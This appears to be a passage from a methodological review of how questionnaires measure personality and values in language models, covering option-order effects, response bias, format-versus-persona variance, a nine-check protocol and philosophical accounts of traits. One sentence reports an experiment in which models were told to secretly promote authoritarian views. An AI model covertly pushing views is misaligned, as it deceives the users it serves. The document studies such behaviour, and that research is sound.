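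Instruction training also made models' self-descriptions more socially desirable in two studies that used different prompts, so this finding doesn't depend on one format. Zierahn and colleagues found the shift when they compared instruction-trained models with the corresponding base models. Serapio-García and colleagues found that the instruction-trained versions of Llama 2 and Mixtral scored higher on the four desirable traits and lower on neuroticism. Chat models don't necessarily have strongly desirable profiles, however. Once Meyer and colleagues had separated out response bias, the models in their sample clustered near the middle of each trait.

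Instructions to express a trait or view can change scores much more than most format changes do. When Serapio-García and colleagues asked Flan-PaLM 540B to play characters at the lowest and highest levels of a trait, its median scores differed by an average of 3.67 points out of a possible 4. In Einwiller and colleagues' experiments, telling models to secretly promote authoritarian views increased agreement with authoritarian statements in 15 of 17 models. These models clearly respond to the content of a prompt, even if its layout also affects their answers.

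### Values in questionnaires and in everyday decisions

Jung, Lutz and colleagues, in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, varied the items and prompts in tests of sexism, racism and morality and found moderate reliability across 17 models. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, found that models' decisions about practical problems were much less sensitive to wording than their answers to a questionnaire.

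The questionnaire has 40 short descriptions of people, which measure ten values such as security, achievement and benevolence. For the decisions, Huang and colleagues collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit. One came from a parent whose former partner wanted to introduce their son to a new girlfriend. The 15,000 questions each gave the models four possible actions, each written to express a different value. A model's score for a value was the share of its choices that expressed it.

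The researchers used five versions of each prompt and calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation across versions divided by the mean. It averaged 9.3 percent for the questionnaire and 2.5 percent for the decisions. At those averages, a questionnaire score with a mean of 4.0 would have a standard deviation of about 0.37, and a value chosen 10 percent of the time would have a standard deviation of 0.25 percentage points.

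Part of this difference comes from the amount of data. The questionnaire has about four descriptions for each value, whereas about 6,000 of the decision questions include an action expressing that value. If a new wording changed hundreds of individual choices in different directions, the changes would largely cancel out in the total. The 2.5 percent therefore describes a model's overall pattern of choices, and the model could still give the same parent different advice when the wording changes.

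The five questionnaire prompts also differed in meaning. One asked the model about its "personality" or "inclinations", another asked about its reasoning patterns and the principles guiding its responses, and a third told it to answer like an individual reflecting on an internal state. A respondent could reasonably answer them differently. Huang and colleagues varied the wording but do not report testing option order, so the figures can't show whether practical decisions would also be steadier if the options were reversed.

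The order of a model's priorities was more stable than its exact scores. Most models rated self-direction, universalism and benevolence highly, and power, achievement and tradition lower. When Huang and colleagues repeated the questionnaire in Chinese, each model's ten scores correlated with its English scores at 0.95 or higher. These results support claims about which values a model ranks first and last on the questionnaire, but not about small differences between neighbouring values.

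But the values the models reported in the questionnaire had an average correlation of only 0.32 with the values shown in their decisions, compared with 0.41 for people. A model's stated priorities can therefore stay much the same in two languages and still poorly predict the advice it gives.

### When the reading method causes the change

*My Answer is C* documents a mismatch between models' first-token probabilities and their written answers. This mismatch causes some apparent changes of opinion. Suppose option A is "agree" and option B is "disagree", and a model gives "I" a probability of 0.93 as the first token, A 0.04 and B 0.03. A researcher who compares only the labels will record "agree". If the options are reversed and the probabilities stay the same, the researcher will record "disagree", although the model might write "I agree with this statement" both times.

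In such a case, the instability comes from the method of reading the answer, as it often did in Hua and colleagues' factual tests. Reading the whole answer would fix this, but the stance a model takes in its written answer can also change with the prompt, as GPT-3.5's did on the Political Compass.

Meyer and colleagues compared option probabilities with generated answers and found the same overall pattern of response bias. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they restricted the open models to valid options and always took the most likely one, so both methods should usually select the same answer. Researchers need to compare the chosen options with unrestricted text to find out whether the bias also affects ordinary writing.

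Einwiller and colleagues' open answers come closer to this. Scores from these answers were less stable when the options were reversed, but they better predicted what models wrote in response to realistic requests. The reading method with the most stable scores had no predictive value in that study, so stability alone would have been a poor basis for choosing a method.

### Comparisons with people

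The difference between people and models in Meyer and colleagues' study is unusually robust. People who agree strongly with positively keyed items tend to disagree with reverse-keyed ones, and their average raw answers to the two kinds of item correlated at −0.69 to −0.82. Across models, the correlations were +0.61 to +0.81. Models that gave higher numbers to statements about worrying also tended to give higher numbers to statements about staying calm. The correlations remained positive when the researchers excluded five models that gave the same number to every item.

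Meyer and colleagues also examined 29 scales and tasks on personality and risk-taking. The more evenly a test mixed the two kinds of item, the less consistent the models' answers appeared. The correlation was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people. The relationship held under all ten combinations of settings they tried, which included reversed options, different reading methods and conversations that showed the earlier questions. The least biased models came closer to people. Average bias was 0.23 for proprietary models and 0.48 for open ones, compared with 0.09 for the average person.

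A narrower claim, that models agree with too many statements, holds up less well. Sühr and colleagues found this tendency in all three of their older models. They measured it by subtracting the average score on reverse-keyed items, after flipping those scores, from the average on positively keyed items. This gives twice the bias that Meyer and colleagues report. The difference was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, while human averages were close to zero. But in Meyer and colleagues' larger sample, some models leaned towards high answers and others towards low ones.

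Models also seem to differ from one another less than people do, at least in their practical decisions. In Huang and colleagues' study, the value profiles of every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or higher, while correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Some of the human variation is noise, because each person answered only about 110 questions, while most models answered 15,000 under each of five prompts. Averaging across the 47 people removes much of that noise, and their combined profile correlated with the models' profile at 0.99. The researchers note that models gave higher scores overall, another difference in level that a correlation doesn't reflect.

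This uniformity can create false contrasts in experiments that treat repeated answers as a population. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* gives the example of a test for the false consensus effect, people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their preferences. Respondents make a choice and estimate the share of people who would choose the same. If a model picks the same option in nearly every run, the "actual" share is close to 100 percent, but the model may estimate 60 percent, which could be reasonable for humans. The model then appears to underestimate agreement, but only because the researcher compared its estimate with its own repeated answers. The paper recommends comparing the estimate with the choices of a separate population.

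## What checks should a claim about a model's traits or values pass?

The most basic check is whether the trait or value being measured affects the answers more than the format does. An experiment that changes only the format can show that a score moves by half a point, but not whether half a point is a lot. Researchers therefore have to vary both the format and the trait or value in the same experiment.

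### Format against persona

Schwager and colleagues did this with personas, since a model that plays different characters should give different answers. They used five short descriptions of invented people, such as a 28-year-old who likes technology, photography and yoga and puts off looking at her finances. They wrote five versions each of the persona's wording, the task instruction, the questionnaire item and the option labels (1 to 5, I to V, A to E, a to e, and x1 to x5). Combined with the five personas, these make 5⁵ = 3,125 prompts per item. They took the items from the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad, and measured the probabilities that 13 open models with up to 14 billion parameters assigned to the five options.

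To compare two prompts, they calculated the Wasserstein distance between the resulting distributions. On a Likert scale, this means adding up each distribution from the lowest step and summing the gaps between the running totals:

| Step on the scale | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, first prompt | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Probability, second prompt | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
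| Running total, first prompt | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Running total, second prompt | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Gap | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 |

The gaps add up to 0.55, so the two prompts differ by about half a step. Differences of this size were normal. On the Big Five Inventory, two supposedly equivalent prompts for the same persona differed by an average of 0.50 steps for the steadiest model and 1.05 for the least steady.

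The next step is to divide the total variation among the five components. Schwager and colleagues calculated how much the squared distances between prompts shrink when one component stays fixed. If fixing the persona removes 20 percent of the variation, the persona's share, *R*²(persona), is 0.20. The artifact share is the part of the explained variation that does not come from the persona:

artifact share = Σ*R*²(other four components) / [Σ*R*²(other four components) + *R*²(persona)].

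Suppose the persona explains 20 percent of the variation, the instruction 15, the option labels 10, the item wording 3 and the persona wording 2. The last four add up to 30 of the 50 percent explained, so the artifact share is 60 percent.

In the experiment, the artifact share exceeded 50 percent for many items. The persona's effect grew with model size, but some items still had an artifact share above 50 percent at 14 billion parameters. On the Short Dark Triad, the median item's artifact share was between 80 and 100 percent in most models. Changes to the instruction and the option labels usually affected the answers more than paraphrases of the persona or the item did.

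A threshold of 50 percent is stricter than it sounds because the artifact share combines four of the five components, so it would be 80 percent if all five mattered equally. The share also depends on the choice of personas, since five very different characters would produce more variation than five similar ones. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions may contain too little about the traits in question. For example, a taste for yoga and photography tells a model little about how manipulative someone is. An artifact share is therefore specific to a particular combination of model, questionnaire and prompts.

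The experiment used only small models with reasoning turned off, so the findings may not apply to the strongest current models. It also did not vary the order of the options. Reversing the options caused some of the largest shifts in other studies, so including this change might have raised the artifact share further.

### Format against differences between models

Many published claims compare models instead of personas. Researchers often place models on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which arranges countries along two axes, from survival to self-expression and from traditional to secular values. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked 12 models the map's ten survey questions and calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for every pair of model and question:

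ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture.

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of ten answers to the same prompt. σ_prompt is the standard deviation across 30 system prompts, each combining a neutral, friendly or combative tone with one of ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "a typical person". σ_culture is the standard deviation of the models' average answers to the question. A ratio above 1 means one model's answers vary more than the average answers of different models do.

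The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 (42 percent) of the 117 pairs with enough valid answers. It exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions for GPT-4o and on only two for GPT-4o mini. Changing the tone moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.41 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries, but moved a small Qwen model by at most 0.11.

The ratio is strict by design because it adds the standard deviations for sampling and wording. If the two vary independently, their combined standard deviation is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is less than their sum. With 0.6 for each and a σ_culture of 1, the ratio is 1.2, but it would be 0.85 if it used the combined standard deviation. The ratio also describes a single run of the survey, and an average over 30 prompts would be much steadier. A high ratio is a good reason to distrust a position based on one prompt, but researchers may still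 be able to distinguish the models.

A low median ratio can also hide a model whose answers change with the prompt. The question about whether homosexuality is justifiable had a median ratio of 0.57, partly because several models always gave the highest rating. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its original answer under 25 of the 29 other prompts, although the changes were fairly small (a standard deviation of 1.23 on a ten-point scale). With the neutral tone, all ten models that answered enough questions still landed in the self-expression half of the map, consistent with the broad result of earlier research.

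The template can also change which persona ranks highest. In *Persona Non Grata*, Guerra-Solano and Li (2026) had five open models answer about 5,000 multiple-choice questions under 41 personas, such as a biologist or a religious person. They combined four ways of assigning the persona, four ways of asking the question and three temperatures, which control how random the sampling is. One template was just the persona's name, while another told the model to adopt the identity and stay in strict accordance with its nature. The best and worst personas differed between a setting they had identified as stable and one they had identified as unstable.

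These scores are accuracies, but the same thing could happen to a claim about which persona is the most agreeable. The two settings also differed in temperature and in whether the model had to explain its answer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the template. In a separate analysis, though, how the question was asked caused more instability than temperature did. Naming the best of 41 personas is also fragile, because a small change can reorder personas with nearly equal scores.

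### A worked comparison of two variances

The table gives invented extraversion scores for two models under four formats.

| | Format 1 | Format 2 | Format 3 | Format 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Model B | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.3 |

A researcher who used only Format 1 would report that Model A is clearly more extraverted, and one who used only Format 2 would report the opposite. The models' averages are 0.05 above and below their mean of 3.35, so the variance between models is 0.05² = 0.0025. Model A's scores differ from its average by 0.4, −0.4, 0.2 and −0.2, so its variance across formats is 0.10. Model B's is 0.05. The average variance across formats is therefore 0.075, which is 30 times the variance between models, so these data can't support a ranking.

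Now suppose Model B had scored 1.5 points lower under every format. Format would affect the scores as much as before, with the variance across formats still at 0.075, but the variance between models would rise to 0.64. Model A would score higher under all four formats, so the claim that it is more extraverted would be safe.

The ranking in the table changes because each format affects the two models differently, which statisticians call an interaction. If a format raised both scores by one point, the ranking would stay the same. The artifact share can miss an interaction because it counts only the average effect of each component. In the table, the formats' averages across the two models are 3.4, 3.3, 3.4 and 3.3, which also have a variance of 0.0025. The artifact share would therefore be 50 percent, but 94 percent of the total variation comes from the interaction. Interactions also left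 much of the variation unexplained in Schwager and colleagues' data, so researchers should report them separately.

Researchers who have already given many models a questionnaire with both kinds of item can make a similar comparison without collecting new data. In Meyer and colleagues' framework, the trait moves a model's average raw answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, while response bias moves them in the same direction. If trait and bias are unrelated, the covariance of the two averages across models is therefore

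variance of bias − variance of trait.

A positive correlation between the two averages means that models differ more in response bias than in the trait.

### A protocol of nine checks

The table lists the checks in a workable order, except that preregistration has to happen before the researcher collects any data.

| Check | Failure it catches | Cost | Claims that need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both option orders | Answers that follow a letter or position | Twice as many questions | Any claim based on listed options |
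| Several label sets and separators | A score that depends on one layout | About ten formats per item | Exact scores and small differences |
| Paraphrases | A score that depends on one wording | Writing and vetting the versions | Claims about a general trait |
| A neutral option | Preferences created by a forced choice | More ties, so fewer usable answers | "The model prefers X to Y" |
| A content-free control | Answers that ignore the statement | One extra item per format | Any questionnaire score |
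| Named access settings | Results that hold for one version or client | Record-keeping, or a repeat through a second client | Claims about a commercial model by name |
| The full spread | A lucky or selected format | A few lines in the paper | All claims |
| Preregistration | Choosing the analysis after seeing the results | Planning time | Tests of a hypothesis |
| A behavioural test | Self-descriptions that don't match behaviour | New tasks and human raters | Persona-level attributions |

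A broad claim such as "this model is agreeable" needs all of these checks, but a narrow claim needs fewer. For example, to find out whether an update changed a model's answers to one fixed questionnaire, a developer can ask the questions repeatedly before and after the update, using the same prompt and settings.

### Options, labels and wording

Researchers can randomize the answer order each time they ask a question, instead of asking every question in both orders. This requires no extra queries and prevents a preference for one label from consistently skewing the results towards one answer, but the bias remains in the data as noise. Researchers also need to record the order used for each answer to calculate a position-lock fraction. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) used random ordering, but its labels were always 1 and 2, so its experiments could not show whether letters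 would have given different results.

Neither method catches a tendency to agree with every statement, which calls for equal numbers of positively keyed and reverse-keyed items.

Combining the first three checks multiplies the number of prompts. Two orders, five label sets, five separators and five paraphrases make 250 prompts per item, or 12,500 for a 50-item questionnaire. A random sample of 20 combinations, ten in each order, reduces this to 1,000. That is enough to estimate the average and the typical spread, but finding the extremes takes a directed search like the one FormatSpread uses to compute its intervals.

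Adding items can't make up for using a single format. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, divides the variance of an average score into parts that shrink at different rates. For *N* items and *V* prompt versions, a simplified form is

variance of the average = σ²_item / *N* + σ²_prompt / *V* + σ²_interaction / (*N* × *V*).

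If the item variance is 1, the prompt variance is 0.04 and there is no interaction, going from 10 items to 1,000 with one prompt lowers the standard error from 0.37 to 0.20. Adding more items cannot lower it below 0.20, but using ten prompts with 1,000 items lowers it to 0.07. A confidence interval that leaves out the prompt term narrows as the researcher adds items, but it does not include the error from using only one prompt.

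Messing recommends a small pilot study first, because prompt wording isn't always the largest source of error. In a test where three AI judges rated the safety of models' answers, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8 percent of the variance, the wording of the judges' prompt for less than 0.5 percent, and the interaction between the two for another 12.4 percent. Using three prompts and three judges cut the standard error by 49 percent at nine times the original cost. The largest design tested cost 120 times as much and cut the error by only another 5 percent. In trait studies that use AI judges to classify free text, adding a second judge may therefore reduce error more than adding a tenth paraphrase.

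### A neutral option and a blank item

The effect of a neutral option depends on the task. GPT-4o chose "No preference" in every comparison when Khan and colleagues offered that option, but *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) reports much smaller effects in tests of social bias. Adding a third option to those tests rarely changed the measured preference by more than 5 percentage points, and models that still picked a side chose much as they had under forced choice. The third option in the paper's comparison task was "Prefer not to answer", which does not mean the same as having no preference. It also always came last, and position bias could make models choose it more or less often, so researchers should vary the neutral option's position too.

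In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) show that letting a model decline to choose can either raise or lower the correlation between two measures of its values. They ranked the values of 24 models twice, first by asking which of two abstract values matters more, then from the models' choices in concrete dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the rankings was about 0.2 when both tests forced a choice. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, which probably removed comparisons where it had no firm preference. But when the dilemmas also allowed these answers, the correlation dropped to around zero or below for many models.

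The drop occurred because the researchers excluded neutral answers when they ranked the values, and some models gave almost no other answers. Sixteen values make 120 pairs, so if a model is neutral on 90 percent of them, only 12 answers remain for ranking all 16 values. It would be better to report the share of neutral answers as a separate result and rank only the values that the remaining answers can separate.

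Researchers should also count refusals separately. In Nguyen and Ahmad's study, Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer the questions on abortion and homosexuality under every prompt. If the researchers had recorded these refusals as zero variation, the model would have looked perfectly reliable on both questions.

In the content-free control, the researcher replaces the statement with a blank, as Song and colleagues did, or offers two identical options. The control is especially useful for models that appear stable. In Schwager and colleagues' study, rewording the persona had almost no effect on the smallest Llama model, but replacing it with a different persona had almost no effect either, because the model did not use the description.

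A control prompt should differ from the test prompt only in content. *AfriSyCo* (2026) reports an experiment on how far a confidently worded suggestion sways models' answers. Adding an instruction to verify independently made models less likely to choose the suggested answer overall, but it nearly doubled the additional effect of confident wording, from 20.5 to 40.2 percentage points. A prompt with such an instruction is therefore a different treatment, even if it looks like a cautious baseline.

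### Settings, spread and preregistration

"Claude" or "GPT" is too vague a description of what a researcher tested. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, asks for the exact version, the date of access, the temperature, the limits on output length, the rules for retrying failed answers and the full prompt, including any system message. Won and colleagues' results are a reason to record the client and the reasoning setting too, since apparent indifference in Claude Code sometimes became a clear choice through the API. Keeping these records takes little effort, but to find out whether a result depends on the settings, the researcher also has to repeat at least part of the study through another client.

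A report should include every format tested, because selective reporting can make an unstable result look robust. A simulation in Vaccaro measured anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to influence an estimate, under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and method of analysis. The results ranged from strong anchoring to strong effects in the opposite direction. A researcher could pick three models that all showed human-like anchoring and present them as a robustness check. The range is wider than format alone would produce, because the simulation also varied the model, question and method of analysis, but a researcher could selectively report results for different option labels in the same way.

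A useful report gives the average, the lowest and highest scores, the results for each option order and the share of formats that support the conclusion. For a position on a map, Nguyen and Ahmad recommend a confidence region and the noise-to-signal ratio of each question. They also suggest leaving out questions with a ratio above 1, which would remove a median of four of the ten questions per model. Researchers who adopt such a rule should do so in advance, since dropping questions can change a model's position on the map.

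Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, prompts and analysis before collecting the data. Vaccaro's template also includes a question about how many prompts and models the researcher tried in pilot studies. According to Vaccaro, Horton and colleagues object that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low costs make it easier to search for a prompt that gives the desired result. Sharing the code lets others reproduce the final prompt but doesn't reveal the ones the researcher discarded.

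The reply is convincing, though preregistration can't stop someone from running the study first and registering it afterwards. Preregistering a single prompt also doesn't make it representative. Researchers would do better to preregister a set of formats and a rule for combining the results. For example, the rule could count Model A as more agreeable only if it scores higher in both option orders and in at least 90 percent of the sampled formats.

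### A test of behaviour

A score can pass every check so far and still not predict what the model does. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models' questionnaire answers with their behaviour in four tasks, including a risky card game and a test of whether they give in to other people's wrong answers. Big Five scores did not predict behaviour, even within the same conversation. On the three tasks that involve deliberate choices, the highest correlations were 0.06 to 0.07. Questions about the model's intentions in the specific task predicted behaviour better, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.67.

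Broad traits predict specific actions only weakly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20, so the comparison is a little unfair to the models. Intentions may have predicted behaviour better because the model could see its earlier answer and acted consistently with it. When the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations, the connection disappeared for giving in to wrong answers and survived mainly for behaviour that depended less on the immediate prompt. A behavioural test should therefore start a new conversation.

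A test of a trait should also include more than one kind of task. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) compares how nine models behaved when they made decisions of their own, gave advice and carried out tasks. The correlation between a model's profiles in these situations averaged 0.76 but ranged from 0.37 to 0.97. A trait measured only in advice might not appear when the same model works as an agent.

This check is the most expensive because it needs human raters, and AI judges are not a safe replacement for them. In Contreras's study, the models' descriptions of their own responsiveness correlated at .53 with AI judges' ratings but at only .18 with people's ratings. Using AI judges alone would have made that scale look much more valid. The questionnaire did better on verbosity, where self-descriptions and human ratings correlated at .40. A behavioural test can therefore also show which of a questionnaire's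 scales are worth keeping.

### Are the prompts really equivalent?

All comparisons of this kind assume that the different versions of a prompt mean the same thing. If they don't, a change in the answers may be a sensible response to a different question. Messing explicitly requires that all versions measure the same construct, and advises treating a change of answer format or reasoning mode as a separate factor.

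Some of Schwager and colleagues' variants are open to this objection. In the original description, the 28-year-old sometimes procrastinates on financial reviews, but in one rewording she struggles financially and is under heavy economic pressure. Someone with those problems could reasonably agree more strongly that they worry a lot. One instruction also includes an example about liking to spend time with others, which might influence answers about extraversion.

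Schwager and colleagues answer that, for most combinations of model and item, the most questionable variants, which reworded the persona or the item, caused the smallest shifts, while option labels, which have no bearing on personality, were among the main causes of variation. This is a good defence of their overall conclusion. Their other argument is weaker. They say that exact equivalence between prompts would defeat the purpose, since a model would always give the same answers to prompts it can't distinguish. But a person can easily see that one form uses letters and another uses numbers, and still give the same answers on both.

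Researchers can check only approximately whether reworded prompts ask for the same thing. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), three people rated whether pairs of reworded instructions asked for the same task, and their average score was 76 out of 100. Three language models gave average scores of 79 to 84. Researchers can use such ratings to find bad paraphrases, but not to tell whether the remaining differences affect the measured trait.

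Strict vetting also creates a problem, because the paraphrases that pass tend to be close ones, which are the least likely to change an answer. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) discarded a paraphrase if either of two judges rejected it on any criterion. On the 262 prompts that remained, it found no reliable change in how often four models put a living subject ahead of an object. The paper notes that this doesn't rule out effects of other rewordings.

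A more direct test is to give both versions to people. If their average scores change as much as the model's, the two wordings probably differ in meaning. If only the model's score changes, format is a better explanation. This test requires an additional human survey, which Schwager and colleagues did not include.

Paraphrasing also weakens comparisons with existing human data, because the people surveyed answered the original wording. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" to avoid refusals from one model, and the question had a median noise-to-signal ratio of 1.45. When they restored the survey's wording, which asks how important God is, the ratio fell to 0.95. Researchers who compare models with people should report results from the original wording as the main finding and use paraphrases to test how much that finding depends on the wording. They should report the effects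 of labels and option order separately, since those changes clearly preserve meaning.

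## What does a failed check say about the model itself?

Suppose a model agrees with "I start conversations" when "agree" is the first option and disagrees when it is the second. The score alone can't show that the model is sociable, but the reversal is compatible with at least four conclusions about the model:

| Conclusion | What it means in this case | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
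| There is no trait | The model has no general tendency to be sociable or reserved | No measure, including ratings of its conversations, predicts how sociably it behaves |
| The instrument misses the trait | The model behaves sociably, but the questionnaire doesn't detect it | Another measure gives steady results that predict behaviour |
| The trait exists only relative to a context | The model is sociable as a tutor, say, and reserved as a coding assistant | Results are steady within each context and differ between contexts |
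| The question constructed the answer | The model had no answer until a detail of the question produced one | Answers change in predictable ways with the question and don't carry over to other tasks |

More than one of these can be true of the same model. For example, it could construct its answers to a questionnaire and still have a stable way of talking to people. The first conclusion is the hardest to establish, because a researcher would have to rule out every reasonable way of measuring the trait.

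### Can a questionnaire show that a model has no stable character?

Song and colleagues ask whether language models have developed a personality, and answer "We Don't Know!" By personality they mean consistent patterns of behaviour, and they set aside emotion and consciousness. In their experiments, five models' answers did not depend properly on the test statements. The researchers therefore reject human self-assessment tests as a measure of a model's personality, but they do not rule out that a model has one.

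This caution is justified, since they did not measure behaviour outside the questionnaire, and a questionnaire can miss differences in that behaviour. In Contreras's study, people's ratings showed differences between models' ordinary responses that the models' self-descriptions barely tracked. Zierahn and colleagues suggest that the Big Five may be the wrong traits to look for in a language model, because four of the five were almost indistinguishable in their data.

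Tosato and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion from how answers varied when they shuffled and paraphrased personality items. They write in their abstract that the results suggest current models "lack the architectural foundations for genuine behavioral consistency". In the introduction and conclusion, they say only that models may lack these foundations.

The data can't support a conclusion about architecture because the experiments varied the models' size, persona, reasoning and conversation history, but did not compare different architectures trained in the same way. The researchers suggest that a model trained on diverse internet text learns to simulate many personalities at once, which may prevent it from having a stable core. If so, different training might make the same architecture more consistent.

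One of their results also counts against the claim. When they told models to answer as a Buddhist monk, the answers varied significantly less than the default assistant's. The same architecture can therefore produce steadier answers, although a monk's answers to many of the items may be more obvious.

Tosato and colleagues contrast models with people, who they say have relatively stable views of themselves. But their human data consist of averages and differences between people. To test the contrast, they would need to give the same people the questionnaire in many orders, as they did with the models.

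They also warn that answers two or three standard deviations from a model's average could appear as sudden and dangerous changes in behaviour. With a standard deviation of 0.3, such an answer is 0.6 to 0.9 points from the average, less than the distance between "agree" and "strongly agree". A questionnaire can't show whether a change of that size matters for behaviour. The researchers acknowledge that self-reports may not reflect behaviour and that nobody has formally validated these questionnaires for language models. But the results show that the scores are unstable, which is a good reason not to use them to certify a model as safe.

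### Constructed answers

Khan and colleagues favour the last conclusion in the table. GPT-4o's answers ranked the value of lives in different countries when they gave it no neutral option, but expressed no preference when they did. They infer that models' outputs are "largely constructed responses to specific elicitation paradigms", meaning that the way a question is asked helps create the preference being measured.

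Psychologists had already reached a similar view of people. In "The Construction of Preference" (1995), Paul Slovic argued that people often work out a preference when someone asks for it, instead of recalling one they already have. The best-known evidence is the preference reversal, which Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein first reported in 1971. Given bets like an 8 in 9 chance of winning $4 and a 1 in 9 chance of winning $40, many people choose the first but ask for more money to sell the second. This is probably because people focus more on the size of the prize when they name a price in dollars, and more on the chance of winning when they choose.

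Slovic's view allows for people to have some real preferences. Almost everyone prefers $40 to $4, however a researcher asks. Lichtenstein and Slovic later wrote that people construct preferences mainly when a choice is unfamiliar, when things they want conflict, or when they have to turn a feeling into a number. A language model has to do the last of these when it answers a personality item, and the choice may also be unfamiliar to it.

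The comparison works less well for the model that reverses its answer about starting conversations. A price in dollars gives a person a reason to think about the prize, but the letter A has nothing to do with being sociable. If the letter alone decides the answer, the model hasn't constructed a preference about conversations. GPT-4o's ranking of countries is a better example of a constructed preference, because the content affected the answers and the available options determined whether a preference appeared.

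Won and colleagues make a similar distinction. They argue that a model has no single true value for researchers to recover, because its choices depend on the conditions of measurement. They still consider a position-locked result invalid, because it measures the model's response to the option's letter, but they accept results that follow the content as valid for the conditions that produced them. On this view, a researcher should discard the reversed answer about conversations but report both of GPT-4o's answers about lives, together with the options it had.

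A person can answer two kinds of question differently even if they didn't construct the preference when asked. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) tests whether each person has one stable value for an option, which random noise obscures to different degrees when they choose and when they name a price. Suppose someone values a concert ticket at $50 and a researcher offers $60 for it. If the noise in choices has a standard deviation of $8, the person takes the money 89 percent of the time. If the noise in prices has a standard deviation of $25, they name a price below $60 only 66 percent of the time, even though their underlying value is still $50.

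Researchers can estimate this kind of noise in a language model by repeating the question, but they also have to vary the order of the options to tell whether the answers reflect a stable preference.

### The case for real values

Mazeika and colleagues argue that large models have value systems in a meaningful sense and don't merely repeat opinions from their training data. Part of their evidence is that models choose consistently between pairs of outcomes. The utilities fitted to these choices also stayed coherent in several format checks, in which the researchers translated the prompts into seven languages, relabelled the options, changed capitals and phrasing, or added unrelated text.

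The researchers looked for the same utilities outside the original choices in three further experiments. In the first, they trained simple probes to predict an outcome's utility from a model's hidden states as it processed a description of that outcome. In larger models, the probes' predictions accounted for the choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did.

The second experiment used lotteries. If a model values outcomes consistently, a lottery with a 50 percent chance of $100 and a 50 percent chance of nothing should have a utility halfway between those of $100 and nothing. Larger models came closer to this rule, including when the prompt didn't state the probabilities and the model had to estimate them, as with each candidate's chance of winning a future election.

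In the third, the models answered questions in their own words, such as which painting they would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

A preference for the letter A could not produce these results, so they are good evidence that the choices reflect something organized in the model. It is less clear that this is a value, because a model that has learned what people find desirable could represent how good an outcome is without being disposed to bring it about. The probes show that the hidden states contain this information, but not that the model uses it to decide. The museum question is closer to a test of behaviour, but the model is still stating a preference, and its answer has no consequences.

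### When does a system really have a trait?

Two philosophical accounts of belief help explain what more a researcher would need. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett argues that we predict what people will do by assuming they have certain beliefs and desires and will act sensibly on them. The same strategy works for a chess computer. It is much easier to assume that the computer wants to win and can see a threat to its queen than to follow every step of its program. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts has beliefs and desires.

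Dennett argues in "Real Patterns" (1991) that this does not make beliefs convenient fictions. He counts a pattern as real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than listing every item, even if the description contains mistakes that someone then has to correct.

The standard can be applied to the questionnaire. Give a model 100 statements with the options "agree" and "disagree", each in both orders. Listing the 200 answers takes 200 bits, where one bit records one of two equally likely answers. Now compare how well a description of the model's character predicts the answers:

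| The model's behaviour | Answers that a character description predicts | Bits needed to correct its errors |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly follows the content | 90% | About 94 |
| Follows the content on half the statements and picks A on the rest | 75% | About 162 |
| Always picks A | 50% | 200 |

A short character description helps a lot in predicting the model's answers in the first case and somewhat in the second. In the third, it doesn't help at all, whereas "always picks A" predicts every answer. That pattern is real, but it is in the letters the model picks and doesn't reflect personality. The second case matters most for current models, because many of them follow both content and position. For these models, failing the order test weakens the evidence for a trait but doesn't eliminate it.

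On Dennett's account, whether a model is sociable also depends on much more than one questionnaire. If "sociable" accurately predicts how the model behaves in thousands of conversations, a reversed answer on a test is a small exception. But even perfectly stable answers give little reason to call the model sociable if the word predicts nothing outside the test.

Eric Schwitzgebel, in "A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief" (2002), describes a belief as a cluster of dispositions. Someone who believes it is raining will tend, for example, to take an umbrella, say so if asked, and feel surprised if the street is dry. A person has the belief if they match this stereotype closely enough. Schwitzgebel has since extended the account to other attitudes, which he compares to personality traits.

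A match can be partial, so in some in-between cases neither "believes" nor "doesn't believe" is quite right. Schwitzgebel's example is Juliet, a philosophy professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent, but whose spontaneous reactions to her students are biased. The most accurate way to describe her is to state what she tends to do in each kind of situation.

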